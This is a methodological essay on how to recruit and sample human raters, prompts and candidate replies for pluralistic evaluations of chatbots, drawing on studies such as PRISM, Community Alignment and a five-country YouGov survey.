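But these figures describe how scores vary from person to person, while a ranking depends on how the gaps between models vary from person to person. If every model scores 0.09 lower with Bulgarians than with Swedes, adding Bulgarians to the sample lowers every score and leaves the order unchanged. Wightman and colleagues found broadly similar patterns across models. Four models scored between 0.699 and 0.745 overall, and the other six scored 0.611 or less. A different mix of Europeans would probably not close that gap, but it could easily reverse the order of Claude Opus 4.6 (0.703) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.699).

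Age was an exception. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest people worst, but the pattern differed between models. Which model suits young or old people best may therefore depend on how each model behaves, which fits HUMAINE's finding that age divides raters most. The two studies used very different methods, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that a test needs enough older people.

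Country explained much less of the variation for most of the models when Wightman and colleagues repeated the analysis with 21 questions about basic values, such as how important it is to help others or follow rules. The full set of questions also covers matters such as adoption by gay couples and trust in the United Nations, where national politics presumably has more influence.

### When the ratings train the model

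Raters can also affect a verdict by shaping the model before anyone tests it. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five replies to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher for emotional awareness than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in average ratings.

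The researchers then trained seven models on different groups' ratings and had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, score the results. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 3.5 points lower than training on men's. Training on liberals' ratings produced emotional-awareness scores 4.9 points higher than training on conservatives'. The emotional-awareness gap between training on white and Black raters' ratings was 4.6 points.

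These results show that the choice of raters changes how a model behaves, but they don't show which version serves people better. GPT-4o-mini scored every model by one standard of emotional awareness. If Black and white raters disagree about what emotional awareness looks like, a lower score from GPT-4o-mini doesn't mean that Black users would find the model less aware. To find out, the researchers would have needed both groups to rate the finished models.

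How the researchers combined conflicting ratings had a larger effect on toxicity than whose ratings they used:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
| Use the average | 22.9 points |
| Use the majority's rating | 15.8 points |
| Use one rater's rating | 14.6 points |
| Keep only replies on which all raters agree | 3.9 points |

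Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information about safety. That is plausible, but averaging did almost as well, even though it also reduces each reply's ratings to one number. An average can still reflect dissent that a majority vote discards. If three people rate a reply's toxicity as 1, 1 and 5, the majority's rating is 1, while the average rounds to 2. The last row of the table is a poor test of consensus, because raters fully agreed on only about 15% of replies, which left the model much less to learn from. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model is more pluralistic, since it could become more polite to everyone while still reflecting one group's values.

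### Why convenience samples often give the right answer

Social scientists have a good deal of evidence that unrepresentative samples can support sound conclusions. Much of it comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people different versions of a text and compare their answers. In 2015, Mullinix and colleagues compared the results of 20 such experiments on Mechanical Turk and on national probability samples. The effects in the two kinds of sample correlated at 0.75. Coppock (2018), in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*, repeated 12 experiments and found a correlation of 0.85 across 40 effects. No effect was significantly positive in one sample and significantly negative in the other.

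An experiment can find the same effect on Mechanical Turk as in a national sample, even though Mechanical Turk workers are unusually liberal, because it measures a change in opinion. For example, an argument for gun control might raise support from 50% to 60% in a national sample and from 70% to 80% on Mechanical Turk. Support is 20 points higher on Mechanical Turk, but the argument adds 10 points in both samples.

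*Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examined 27 pairs of experiments with 101,745 responses in total. It compared the effect on each subgroup, such as women or Republicans, between the national sample and Mechanical Turk. The two effects differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons, but they were never significant in opposite directions. The choice of sample probably mattered so little because most subgroups within each experiment reacted in much the same way.

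A comparison between two chatbots can work the same way. If conservatives rate every reply 5 points higher than liberals do, the difference disappears when we subtract one chatbot's rating from the other's. If one chatbot is clearer or more accurate, most groups will probably prefer it, and a cheap sample will be enough to identify the better one. People seem to share many tastes in chatbots, since tuning on everyone's pooled ratings produced about three-quarters of the gain in PRISM-X.

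The argument fails when the difference between the chatbots appeals to one group and puts off another, as a religious reply to the loss prompt might. In one experiment, a national sample of Americans gave more anti-abortion opinions after answering a question about God's view of abortion. Chandler and colleagues report that the effect did not appear on Mechanical Turk, presumably because so many workers there are atheists. In another set of experiments, where Krupnikov and Levine expected subgroups to react differently, the correlation between Mechanical Turk and a YouGov sample was only 0.41.

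Coppock and colleagues also left out experiments whose main purpose is measurement, including conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. Choosing between chatbots is more like a conjoint experiment than like reading a persuasive text, because two replies may differ in length, tone, accuracy and moral outlook. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, makes a broader objection in *Treatment interactions can be hard to estimate from data* (2019). He argues that all effects vary between people, so the useful question is how much, and that the answer depends on the topic.

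A high correlation between two samples is also weak evidence that they would rank closely matched chatbots the same way. Large effects in one sample tend to be large in the other, but two leading chatbots may be only a point or two apart, and a small error can then reverse their ranking. The evidence from survey experiments is therefore most useful when one chatbot is well ahead and every group in the pool prefers it, and least useful when scores are close or the chatbots differ in their values, as they often will in a test of pluralism.

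This evidence does not cover tests of pluralism that measure what share of people hold each opinion. In these tests the raters' answers are the target, so any difference between their opinions and those of the population they represent introduces error into the verdict. Suppose an online pool splits 60–30–10 across three positions on car-free streets, while the residents split 50–30–20. A model that copied the pool's split would look perfect, and one that matched the residents would look worse.

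## Choosing the population and drawing the sample

Whether a pool of raters is representative depends on which population the evaluation is about. A chatbot's developer could justify choosing any of at least three: the residents of a country, the chatbot's users, or everyone its answers affect. These populations overlap, but a pool that represents one may not represent another.

### Residents, users or the people affected

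A country's residents are a suitable population for claims about that country, such as a claim to reflect the views of Indian adults. Official statistics describe residents, so researchers can check how far a sample differs from the population. Residents also include future users. Even among PRISM's online participants in late 2023, 16% did not report having used a language model, either directly or inside another product. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds a political consideration, "input legitimacy", which a process has if participants believe that it collected input from an appropriate group and counted that input properly. Many people would accept residents as an appropriate group, since elections count roughly the same people.

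Users know the product better than non-users do, and the company can easily draw a random sample from its list of their accounts. But unhappy users leave. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users like how a chatbot talks about religion and 400 don't. If half of the 400 leave, approval among those who remain rises from 60% to 75%, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) starts with everyone an AI system will affect. Where developers can't ask them all, it suggests choosing a smaller group whose feedback would produce roughly the same system. Developers could choose that group by stratified sampling or the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or the people affected could vote for representatives. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them.

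The choice of survey population can hide the objections of the people a system makes decisions about. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) reports that people who claim benefits are more averse to AI in welfare decisions than people who don't, regardless of how the system trades speed against accuracy. Suppose that claimants are 10% of residents, and that 30% of claimants and 60% of everyone else would accept such a system. A survey of residents would show 57% in favour, even though 70% of claimants object. A survey of users might reach only the officials who operate the system.

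The same person can also answer differently as a user and as a bystander. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) describes research on driverless cars in which 76% of participants preferred cars that save the most lives. But they rated their willingness to buy a car that protects its passengers at 50 out of 100, and one that sacrifices them at 19. A test therefore needs to tell raters which role to take. If a landlord asks a chatbot to write to a tenant, landlords can judge whether the letter is useful, but tenants can better judge whether it is fair. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) discusses whether developers should consider only the user, and concludes that there must at least be limits on what users can get an AI system to do to others.

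For a general-purpose chatbot, residents are usually the best default. A large sample of residents includes users and many of the people affected, and researchers can report results for those groups separately. A sample of users would miss people who are affected by the chatbot but don't use it. For a system that makes decisions about a particular group, that group should be the main population.

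### The objection to relying on public opinion

Some philosophers doubt that any of these populations should decide what a machine does. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online study that gathered about 40 million responses on whom a driverless car should spare. Participants tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status, and people of a healthy weight over those who were overweight. The philosopher John Harris called the work "useless" as a guide to programming cars. Savulescu and colleagues list several reasons for distrust: majorities have held views now regarded as prejudice, mood and wording affect moral judgments, and majority rule can let most people exploit a minority.

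Savulescu and colleagues also give three replies. First, no moral theory commands general agreement. If a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, utilitarians say to divert it, some other theorists say not to, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Second, moral theories themselves rely on the intuitions of a few philosophers, and wording affects those intuitions too. Third, in a democracy, public support counts at least somewhat in a policy's favour. They therefore treat public attitudes as an input to deliberation, with more weight where reasonable people disagree and less where ethicists broadly agree.

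A related objection is that the public lacks expertise. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) cites the journalist Walter Lippmann's warning that the public can't be well informed about every policy, but argues that experts can't dictate a society's values either. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, suggests looking for principles that people widely regard as fair instead of trying to identify the true moral theory. In Behavioral Scientist's *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, the Moral Machine's own team proposes using such data only to inform policymakers.

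These replies are convincing for questions like how to comfort a grieving user, where people reasonably want different things, but much weaker for questions like whether a chatbot may demean an ethnic group. In neither case is the objection a reason to prefer a poor sample over a good one. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, which shares the objection, argues that aligning a model to aggregate preferences means in practice aligning it to whichever preferences "annotation budgets happened to sample". Developers can answer that criticism by choosing a population openly and sampling it well.

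### Probability panels, opt-in quotas and existing surveys

To build a probability-based online panel, an organisation recruits people at random, often by post or in person, and then surveys them repeatedly over the internet. *Baseline Exposure to Common Data Visualization Types Among the U.S. Adult Population* (2026) describes AmeriSpeak, a panel of more than 54,000 members that the research organisation NORC recruits from a frame covering over 97% of US households. Every two weeks, about 1,000 adult members complete the Omnibus survey. NORC selects them at random within 48 strata (groups defined by age, education, sex, and race and ethnicity) and invites more people from groups that tend not to reply.

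That study excluded panel members who answer by telephone because it showed people charts. A test of chatbot replies would have to exclude them too, because few people could compare four long replies read aloud over the phone. The loss would be small, since web respondents make up 93.3% of the panel, or 96.3% after weighting.

The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar (2026), in *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels*. They combined 44 studies from 12 countries that compared such panels with official statistics or traditional surveys. The average error was 23% of the benchmark value (95% confidence interval 18% to 28%), so if the true figure is 20%, an error of that size gives an estimate of 15.4% or 24.6%. This is compatible with the average error of 2.6 percentage points that Pew found for random panels, since that is 23% of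 a benchmark of about 11%.

They found that relative error was 19 points higher for highly sensitive items than for items with no sensitivity, so panels may do worse on questions about religion or sexuality than on everyday topics. Relative error was 15 points lower for questions with ordered answers than for those with unordered categories, which slightly favours rating scales. However, much of the variation between items remained unexplained.

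Nonresponse is severe even in these panels. Ivanovska and colleagues cite a review of 23 panels in which the average recruitment rate was below 20%. If 15% of the people invited join and 60% of members answer a given survey, the answers come from 9% of those invited. Researchers can't calculate an equivalent figure for opt-in panels, because nobody knows how many people saw the invitation. Langer asked one supplier what recruitment "by invitation" meant and learned that it included a banner ad on a social media site. Suppliers also direct members from one survey to another in ways that clients can't see. If a supplier sends churchgoers to a survey about religion, a chatbot test running at the same time may get too few of them.

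Opt-in panels work well for long tasks, though. PRISM's task took participants 70 minutes on average. The follow-up, PRISM-X, took 52 minutes and paid £12 an hour, or about £10.40 per participant.

Reusing an existing survey avoids recruitment. The World Values Survey interviews adults in dozens of countries about topics such as religion, family and politics. *DVMap* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) turned the survey's seventh wave into a test with 21,553 items. A typical item lists 11 traits of a respondent, such as age, income and religion, and the model has to predict that person's answer to a question about values.

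Zhu, Ren and colleagues discarded answers on which people with identical profiles disagreed, which removed about 9% of the data. About two-thirds of the data came from profiles that only one respondent had, so no disagreement could appear there. The test can therefore show whether a model links traits to values, but not whether it reproduces disagreement among similar people. Researchers who reuse the survey can avoid this problem by keeping all the answers. They would still not know which chatbot replies respondents prefer, because the survey didn't show them any. Someone who calls religion very important may still want a secular answer to a question about grief.

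| | Probability panel | Opt-in quota sample | Existing values survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Below a one-off random survey, above an opt-in sample | Low; PRISM cost about £9.90 a person | Almost nothing |
| Coverage | Most households | Volunteers who are online | Many countries, including people offline |
| Nonresponse | Severe but measurable | Unknown | Varies by country |
| Rating long replies | Possible for web members | Well tested, up to about 70 minutes | Impossible |

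A sensible compromise is to run the full task on an opt-in sample and put a few of the same prompts to a probability panel. If the two samples give similar answers, the opt-in results on the other prompts become more credible. If they differ, the developer knows roughly how large the error may be. The developer can then use an existing survey to check whether either sample has the right mix of values.

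### Traits to balance

Suppliers usually offer quotas for age and sex, because official figures exist for both and members readily report them. These quotas correct differences in values between the sample and the population only to the extent that age and sex account for them. Suppose that half of a population is young, and that 60% of its young people and 80% of its older people are religious, which makes 70% overall. In an opt-in pool, 80% of members are young, and only 40% of the young members and 60% of the older ones are religious. A sample drawn without quotas would be 44% religious, 26 points below the population. An age quota would raise this to 50%, leaving a gap of 20 points because the pool's members are less religious than the population in both age groups.

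Zhu, Ren and colleagues show how much disagreement a single country can contain. For each World Values Survey question, they calculated the Shannon entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p_k · ln p_k,

where p_k is the share of people who chose answer k. Entropy is 0 if everyone agrees, and with three possible answers it can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10. The 50–30–20 split on car-free streets has an entropy of 1.03. Nearly half of the questions exceeded 1.0 among American respondents. The threshold is easier to reach on questions with more answers, and entropy treats "agree" and "strongly agree" as simply different, so not all of this is deep conflict. Still, a sample with the right number of Americans could easily contain the wrong mix of opinions.

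They also found that, for some values, religion, income or occupation predicted people's answers much better than country did. That comparison with country doesn't show that religion matters more than age, and in the HUMAINE study age divided chatbot users more than politics or ethnicity did. The best reason to add religion, education and politics is that opt-in pools differ from the public on all three, while a supplier can easily correct imbalances in age and sex.

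A trait needs a quota if it affects both who joins the pool and how people answer. Education plausibly does both, since graduates join online panels more readily and may differ in how long or technical they want replies to be. A pilot with a few hundred people can show which traits predict choices on the test prompts.

Researchers can't balance a sample across every combination of traits. Four age bands, two sexes, three levels of education, three political positions and three religious categories make 216 combinations, so a sample of 1,000 would average fewer than five people in each. It is usually better to set a separate quota for each trait and use combined quotas for only a few, such as age and education.

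Matching a sample to the population on many traits doesn't remove all of its error. In its 2021 comparison, Pew Research Center weighted every sample on 12 variables, including religion, party, internet use and volunteering, and the opt-in samples still had larger errors than the probability-based ones. Quotas on the same traits would probably leave much of that error too.

### How PRISM recruited its raters

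PRISM combined two sampling plans. Kirk and colleagues recruited all 1,500 participants through Prolific in November and December 2023, at a cost of about £14,850. Participants had to be fluent in English and live in the country where they were born, although 12% later reported living outside their country of birth.

The researchers requested 300 people in each of the UK and the US, the smallest sample that Prolific would match to the census. Prolific matched them on age, ethnicity and gender, but not on combinations of these traits, and it gave hard-to-fill places, such as those for people over 65, to other groups. Cyberattacks interrupted some participants, who returned after others had taken their places, so the final samples were 341 in the UK and 386 in the US.

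Kirk and colleagues later tried to match the census more closely. They dropped people with missing details or unbalanced sets of conversations, then resampled by combinations of age, ethnicity and gender. That left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, and some groups' shares still differed from the census by up to about 7 percentage points. The UK sample had too few people over 65, and the US sample had too many white people. Resampling couldn't add Asian women aged 45 to 54 because there were none to draw on.

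Elsewhere, Prolific's members were concentrated in a few countries. For example, all 6,584 eligible members in Africa lived in South Africa. To stop such countries from dominating, the researchers ran separate studies with limited places and balanced them by gender where they could. They count 33 studies, including those in the UK and US. The other 31 ranged in size from 88 people in South Africa to one in Iceland, and a single study of 18 people covered Asia.

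The parts of the dataset support different claims:

- The UK and US samples can support rough statements about English-speaking Prolific members who resemble each country in age, ethnicity and gender. They are too small for most minorities, and Prolific didn't match them on education, religion or politics.
- The other national samples can reveal preferences worth investigating, but can't estimate national opinion. For the 13 people in the German study, even random selection would give a margin of error of about 27 points.
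- The regional groups need careful labels. Of the 118 participants born in Africa, 91 were born in South Africa, so a model's rank "in Africa" is mostly its rank among English-speaking South Africans.
- The full 1,500 don't represent the world. Nearly half came from the UK and US studies, 51% were non-religious and only 31 people were Muslim. They are more useful for developing methods, because every rating is linked to a detailed personal profile.

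### How many people each group needs

If n people from a group answer a question at random and independently, and a share p of them choose an answer, the 95% margin of error is

m = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

The margin is widest at p = 0.5. Setting p to that value and solving for n gives n = 0.9604/m². For a margin of 7 points, n = 0.9604/0.07² = 196.

In a simple random sample, a group that is 5% of the population will make up about 5% of respondents, so getting 196 respondents from that group requires a total sample of about 196/0.05 = 3,920 people. Comparing two groups requires more people in each because both estimates contain error. A 7-point margin on the difference requires 392 people in each group.

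| Margin of error | People needed in the group | Total sample if the group is 5% | People per group to compare two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 97 | 1,940 | 193 |
| 7 points | 196 | 3,920 | 392 |
| 5 points | 385 | 7,700 | 769 |
| 3 points | 1,068 | 21,360 | 2,135 |

A sample of 3,920 people would contain 196 members of the group on average, but it could contain fewer. For a 95% chance of getting at least 196, researchers would need to sample about 4,400 people.

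Oversampling, deliberately recruiting more of a small group than its share of the population, costs far less. At PRISM's £9.90 a person, giving the full task to 3,920 people would cost about £38,800. If researchers instead asked all 3,920 one screening question for 10p each, then gave the full task to the 196 group members and 804 others, the total would fall to about £10,300. They would then have to weight the group back to 5% in any national figure.

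Oversampling a group works only if the panel has enough of its members to recruit. A panel of 54,000 that mirrors the population has about 2,700 people from a 5% group, but only 270 from a 0.5% group. If 60% of those 270 reply, researchers get 162 responses. Pew Research Center notes that small groups are particularly costly to reach in random panels, and that opt-in suppliers advertise their ability to find them. But false claims of membership distort results for small groups most in opt-in samples.

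The formula covers only the chance error of random selection. Langer quotes the American Association for Public Opinion Research as saying that reporting a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample is misleading. Making an opt-in sample larger does not remove the bias of the pool it comes from, so 196 is best treated as a minimum for controlling chance error.

### More prompts or more raters

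The figure of 196 also applies to each prompt separately. A developer with a fixed number of ratings must choose between many prompts with few raters each and fewer prompts with many raters each. Researchers often collect three to five ratings per prompt. With five raters, the margin of error for the share who prefer a reply is about 44 points, which is too wide to estimate how a group divides.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice with simulations fitted to five datasets of human ratings. In each simulation, model A's answers followed the same distribution as people's, and model B's followed a version with added noise. They varied the number of prompts and the number of ratings per prompt, then checked whether a statistical test could detect that A was better. For every dataset, 1,000 or fewer total ratings were enough on at least one measure, nearly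 always with more than 10 raters per prompt. Measures that compare the full distribution of answers, which distributional pluralism requires, gained most from extra raters.

Those simulations treated every rating as independent, but in practice one person usually rates many prompts, so an unusually strict rater affects all of them. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real raters along with their ratings. In one of their datasets, the same 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. With 1,000 ratings and a measure of the difference between answer distributions, this adjustment changed the best design from 40 raters per conversation to 100. In another dataset, where raters worked through batches of 20 comments, it raised the number of ratings required from 500 to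 between 1,000 and 2,500, depending on the measure.

Those totals come from an easy comparison, in which the researchers randomly altered 30% of model B's answers. Telling closely matched models apart would take more data. A design with 1,000 ratings and 100 raters per prompt has only 10 prompts, too few to cover religion, politics, family, grief and the other topics on which groups might differ.

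*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), however, found that in machine translation, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The two findings are compatible because they serve different aims. Ranking systems by average quality works best with many documents, since disagreement between raters mostly averages out, but a researcher who wants to learn how a population divides on a prompt needs many people to answer it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* describes generalizability theory, a method that estimates how much variation comes from prompts, raters and other sources, then calculates how many prompts and raters are needed to reach a target reliability. A small pilot can supply the estimates of variation.

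Raters don't need to see every prompt. Suppose a test has 50 prompts and needs 196 ratings per prompt from each of four groups, or 39,200 ratings in total. If each person rates 20 randomly chosen prompts, the test requires 490 people per group, or 1,960 in all. Having the same 196 people per group rate all 50 prompts would require only 784 people, but each would do two and a half times as much work, and any peculiarity of those 784 would affect every result.

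### People whom panels miss

Online samples exclude people who don't use the internet. *Can Internet Surveys Represent the Entire Population?* (Grewenig, Lergetporer and colleagues, 2023) compares internet users surveyed online with non-users and other internet users interviewed face to face. Non-users' answers differed markedly from those given online, but once the researchers controlled for background, they didn't differ from those of internet users interviewed face to face. The survey method and differences in who took part therefore explained the gap better than being offline did. The researchers consider reweighting online answers a pragmatic solution. This is reassuring for general opinion surveys but less so for chatbot tests, since people who never go online have no experience of the product.

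Panels that recruit from household addresses also tend to miss people in prisons, care homes and homeless shelters. A developer who wants to sell a companion chatbot to care homes would need to recruit residents through the homes and help some of them with reading or typing. The sample would support claims about the homes that took part, but it would support broader claims only if the developer had selected the homes at random from a list.

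PRISM's requirement of fluent English excludes few people in New Zealand but many in India or Mexico, where those who qualify are probably more educated and more exposed to foreign media than the rest of the population. A claim about Indian adults would need raters in several Indian languages, with enough speakers of each to report their results separately.

Translation creates another problem, because a reply that sounds warm in English may sound stiff in Hindi. If Hindi speakers reject it, the cause could be their values or the translator's wording. Researchers can separate the two by randomly assigning bilingual raters to one version or the other. The two groups will be alike on average, so a clear difference in their choices points to the wording or the language itself. Bilingual people may not be typical of either language group, so this test doesn't replace a sample of people who speak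 only one of the languages.

Whether to translate replies depends on the purpose of the test. To compare the preferences of two language groups, researchers should show both groups the same replies, carefully translated. To find out how well a chatbot serves each group, they should have it write a new reply in each language, because that is what users would receive.

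## Choosing prompts and answers that let people disagree

However well raters are sampled, they cannot express a preference for a reply they are never shown. How much this matters depends on how varied chatbots' replies are. The best evidence comes from the five-country survey (Zhang et al., ICLR 2026).

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

The polling company YouGov recruited the respondents and matched each country's sample to the population on age, sex, education and region, and also on race in the United States. Each person saw 20 random prompts from a set of 60. The prompts were ordinary requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a question about which electronics to buy for a five-year-old. Llama 3.3 wrote all four replies to each prompt. One was its default answer, and the researchers picked the other three by hand so that two expressed opposite values and the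 third balanced them.

Seventy percent of these sets varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel identified in the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, such as reason and openness to social change. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and tend to go with distrust of outsiders, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, gender equality and a say in decisions. In a pilot with about 200 people per country, these two dimensions divided people more than individualism or views on gender roles did.

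A choice scored 1 if the reply was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, and 0.5 if it was balanced. Zhang and colleagues averaged each person's scores on each dimension. They also had 21 models answer the same prompts freely, 20 times each, and GPT-4o scored those answers against the balanced reply. In English, nearly all the models leaned secular-rational and self-expressive. The researchers then took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The other 59% leaned further towards tradition or security than any of the models.

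The 41% figure is rough because it ignores every choice of the default reply. Americans picked the default 61% of the time, so someone who usually preferred it is scored only on the prompts where they didn't. Americans saw about 14 prompts each across the two dimensions and, at that rate, chose another reply on five or six, or about three per dimension. With so few choices, chance alone spreads people's scores widely. If everyone picked at random among the three other replies, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and many of them would count as people the models don't match. The clustering of the models' own answers is a more reliable finding because it doesn't depend on this calculation.

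The clustering was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers shifted towards traditional and survival values in Hindi. When prompted for an introduction to a paper on the importance of Wikipedia, a small Llama model emphasized civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

### Why separate samples look alike

Researchers usually build a candidate set by giving one or more models the same prompt several times, with some randomness in word choice. Averaged across the 21 models, 15% of the four-reply sets built this way contained a traditional reply and 30% contained a survival reply. More randomness did not reliably help, because it can change the wording of a reply without changing the values it expresses.

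Zhang and colleagues asked one model for all four replies at once, using the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival reply rose to 53%, although the instruction mentions neither. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of reply in a set makes a second of the same kind less likely.

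If each separate sample has a chance p of being traditional, a set of n samples contains at least one traditional reply with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A probability of 15% for n = 4 implies that p is about 4%. Reaching 60% with separate samples would then take 23 replies per prompt, far more than a rater can compare, and even more if p varies between prompts, as it surely does. The models can write traditional replies but seldom do by default. When a model writes four replies in one pass, it has the first in context as it writes the second, and the instruction leads it to make the second different.

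One of the prompts was "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" Four separate samples from GPT-4o all began "Of course!" and nearly all asked what was on the user's mind. When GPT-4o wrote four responses together, one suggested starting the task for just five minutes and another said life isn't all about productivity. People who disagree about work and leisure could choose differently between those two, but they would find almost nothing to disagree about in the separate samples.

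Other researchers have found a similar lack of variety, though its size is in dispute. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 replies per model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations and measured how similar the replies were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that replies to one prompt look alike on this scale even when their ideas differ. They found that between 20% and 32% of pairs with clearly different ideas also scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but neither team collected human answers for comparison.

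The newer study still found strong concentration. 15 recent models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared it to a river. It also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. The evidence that changing the prompt helps is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of how concentrated the answers are.

### What varied answers do for training

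Zhang and colleagues next tested whether a model can learn a value from each kind of candidate set. They took the prompts from PRISM and built three versions of the data: replies sampled separately from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and sets of four replies that one Llama model wrote together. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always prefers, for example, the most traditional reply. The researchers trained models on those choices, and GPT-4o then judged how often the trained model's replies fitted the value better than the untrained model's. A result of 50% means training did not improve the fit.

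The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation, a common method that makes chosen replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

| Value to learn | Separate samples, one model | Separate samples, 21 models | Written together, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
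| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Across two model sizes and four methods, replies written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 comparisons. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values with examples in its prompt. One model asked for variety beat 21 models sampled separately, even though a developer might expect models from different companies to supply a mixture of values.

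GPT-4o both labelled the training data and marked the results, so the experiment shows that models learned GPT-4o's idea of each value, not any person's preferences. This limitation matters less for the negative result, because if a model can't learn the preferences of a perfectly single-minded judge from ordinary candidate sets, it is unlikely to learn the subtler preferences of real people from them. Zhang and colleagues call their positive result weaker than the negative one because it covers only these two dimensions.

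### Who rated the released dataset

The team then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. In two waves in 2025, a data-labelling company hired 3,603 raters, separate from the survey's 15,000 respondents but in the same five countries, and paid them $28 to $90 an hour. The first set of replies in each conversation had three written together and one default reply, and later sets had four written together. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinion divides on a single prompt, which they cannot do with PRISM.

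The plan was for the raters to match each country's generative AI users in age, gender, ethnicity and education. The company invited suitable people, but many did not complete the work. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The Indian raters were 69% male. All raters needed some English because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the raters' explanations. This probably made it harder to recruit people with less schooling. Among the American raters, 42% had at least some graduate education and only 8% had no education beyond secondary school.

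A second wave focused on under-represented groups, and the researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people whose mix of age, gender and ethnicity is within 10 percentage points of the targets. The age targets describe users of generative AI, not all adults, and only 18% of the American subset is 55 or over. The researchers warn against treating this subset as fully representative, since it isn't balanced on education or politics. The YouGov survey can support a claim about Indian adults, within the limits of a quota sample, but Community Alignment can't. The dataset's strength is its answers, and a developer could show the same candidate sets to a more representative sample.

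### Whether chosen prompts and answers exaggerate disagreement

A sceptic could object that choosing prompts and answers this way manufactures conflict. For each of the 60 survey prompts, the researchers looked for replies that were clearly distinct and equally plausible, and then found that people chose differently among them. Synthetic splits that keep only the disputed pairs have the same fault to a greater degree.

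The charge is only partly fair to the answers. A varied set doesn't force anyone to pick an unusual reply, and most Americans' choices still went to the default. A set of four near-copies would hide any disagreement. But the mix of replies does affect the count. Suppose 60% of people want a secular reply to the loss prompt and 40% want a spiritual one. If the set contains three equally good secular replies and one spiritual reply, the spiritual reply wins with 40% of the votes because the secular replies get only 20% each. The survey had a mild form of this problem, because the default usually shared the values of one of the hand-picked replies. Researchers should therefore count votes by the value a reply expresses as well as by reply.

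Differences in quality can also be mistaken for differences in values. If the only traditional reply is preachy or clumsy, religious people may reject it and so appear to prefer secular advice. A model asked for a traditional reply may well write a caricature of one. In the pilot, people who liked none of the replies could describe what they wanted, and replies based on those descriptions would be a better guide to what traditional users like.

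The charge applies more strongly to the prompts. Raters for Community Alignment began with prompts that Llama had written about subjects such as travel, careers and writing, excluding politics, health and hate speech. They then wrote their own, following instructions to raise something that was important to them or represented their values. *PLURAL* (2026), a later dataset on values in different countries, uses only these self-written prompts for its comparisons, because the others may not contain clear value signals. That makes sense for training a model on values, but it discards the prompts that would show how often values matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports more moral, interpersonal and self-perception content in its sample of Community Alignment than in its samples of two other datasets, one of them from Chatbot Arena (now LMArena).

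A test can meet the objection by using two sets of prompts and reporting the results separately. The natural set is drawn at random from real conversations, with the users' consent, and includes prompts on which everybody agrees. It shows how often disagreement arises in use. The contested set covers topics on which people are known to differ, such as religion, family and immigration, and shows how the model responds when they do. PRISM offers a precedent. *MixDPO* (2026) describes three kinds of PRISM conversations: unguided, guided by the participant's values, and controversial.

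If the two sets were mixed, the overall score would depend on the proportion of prompts from each. Suppose a model gives people in a minority the reply they want on 90% of natural prompts and 40% of contested ones. It would score 65% on a test with equal numbers of each and 85% on a test with nine natural prompts for every contested one.

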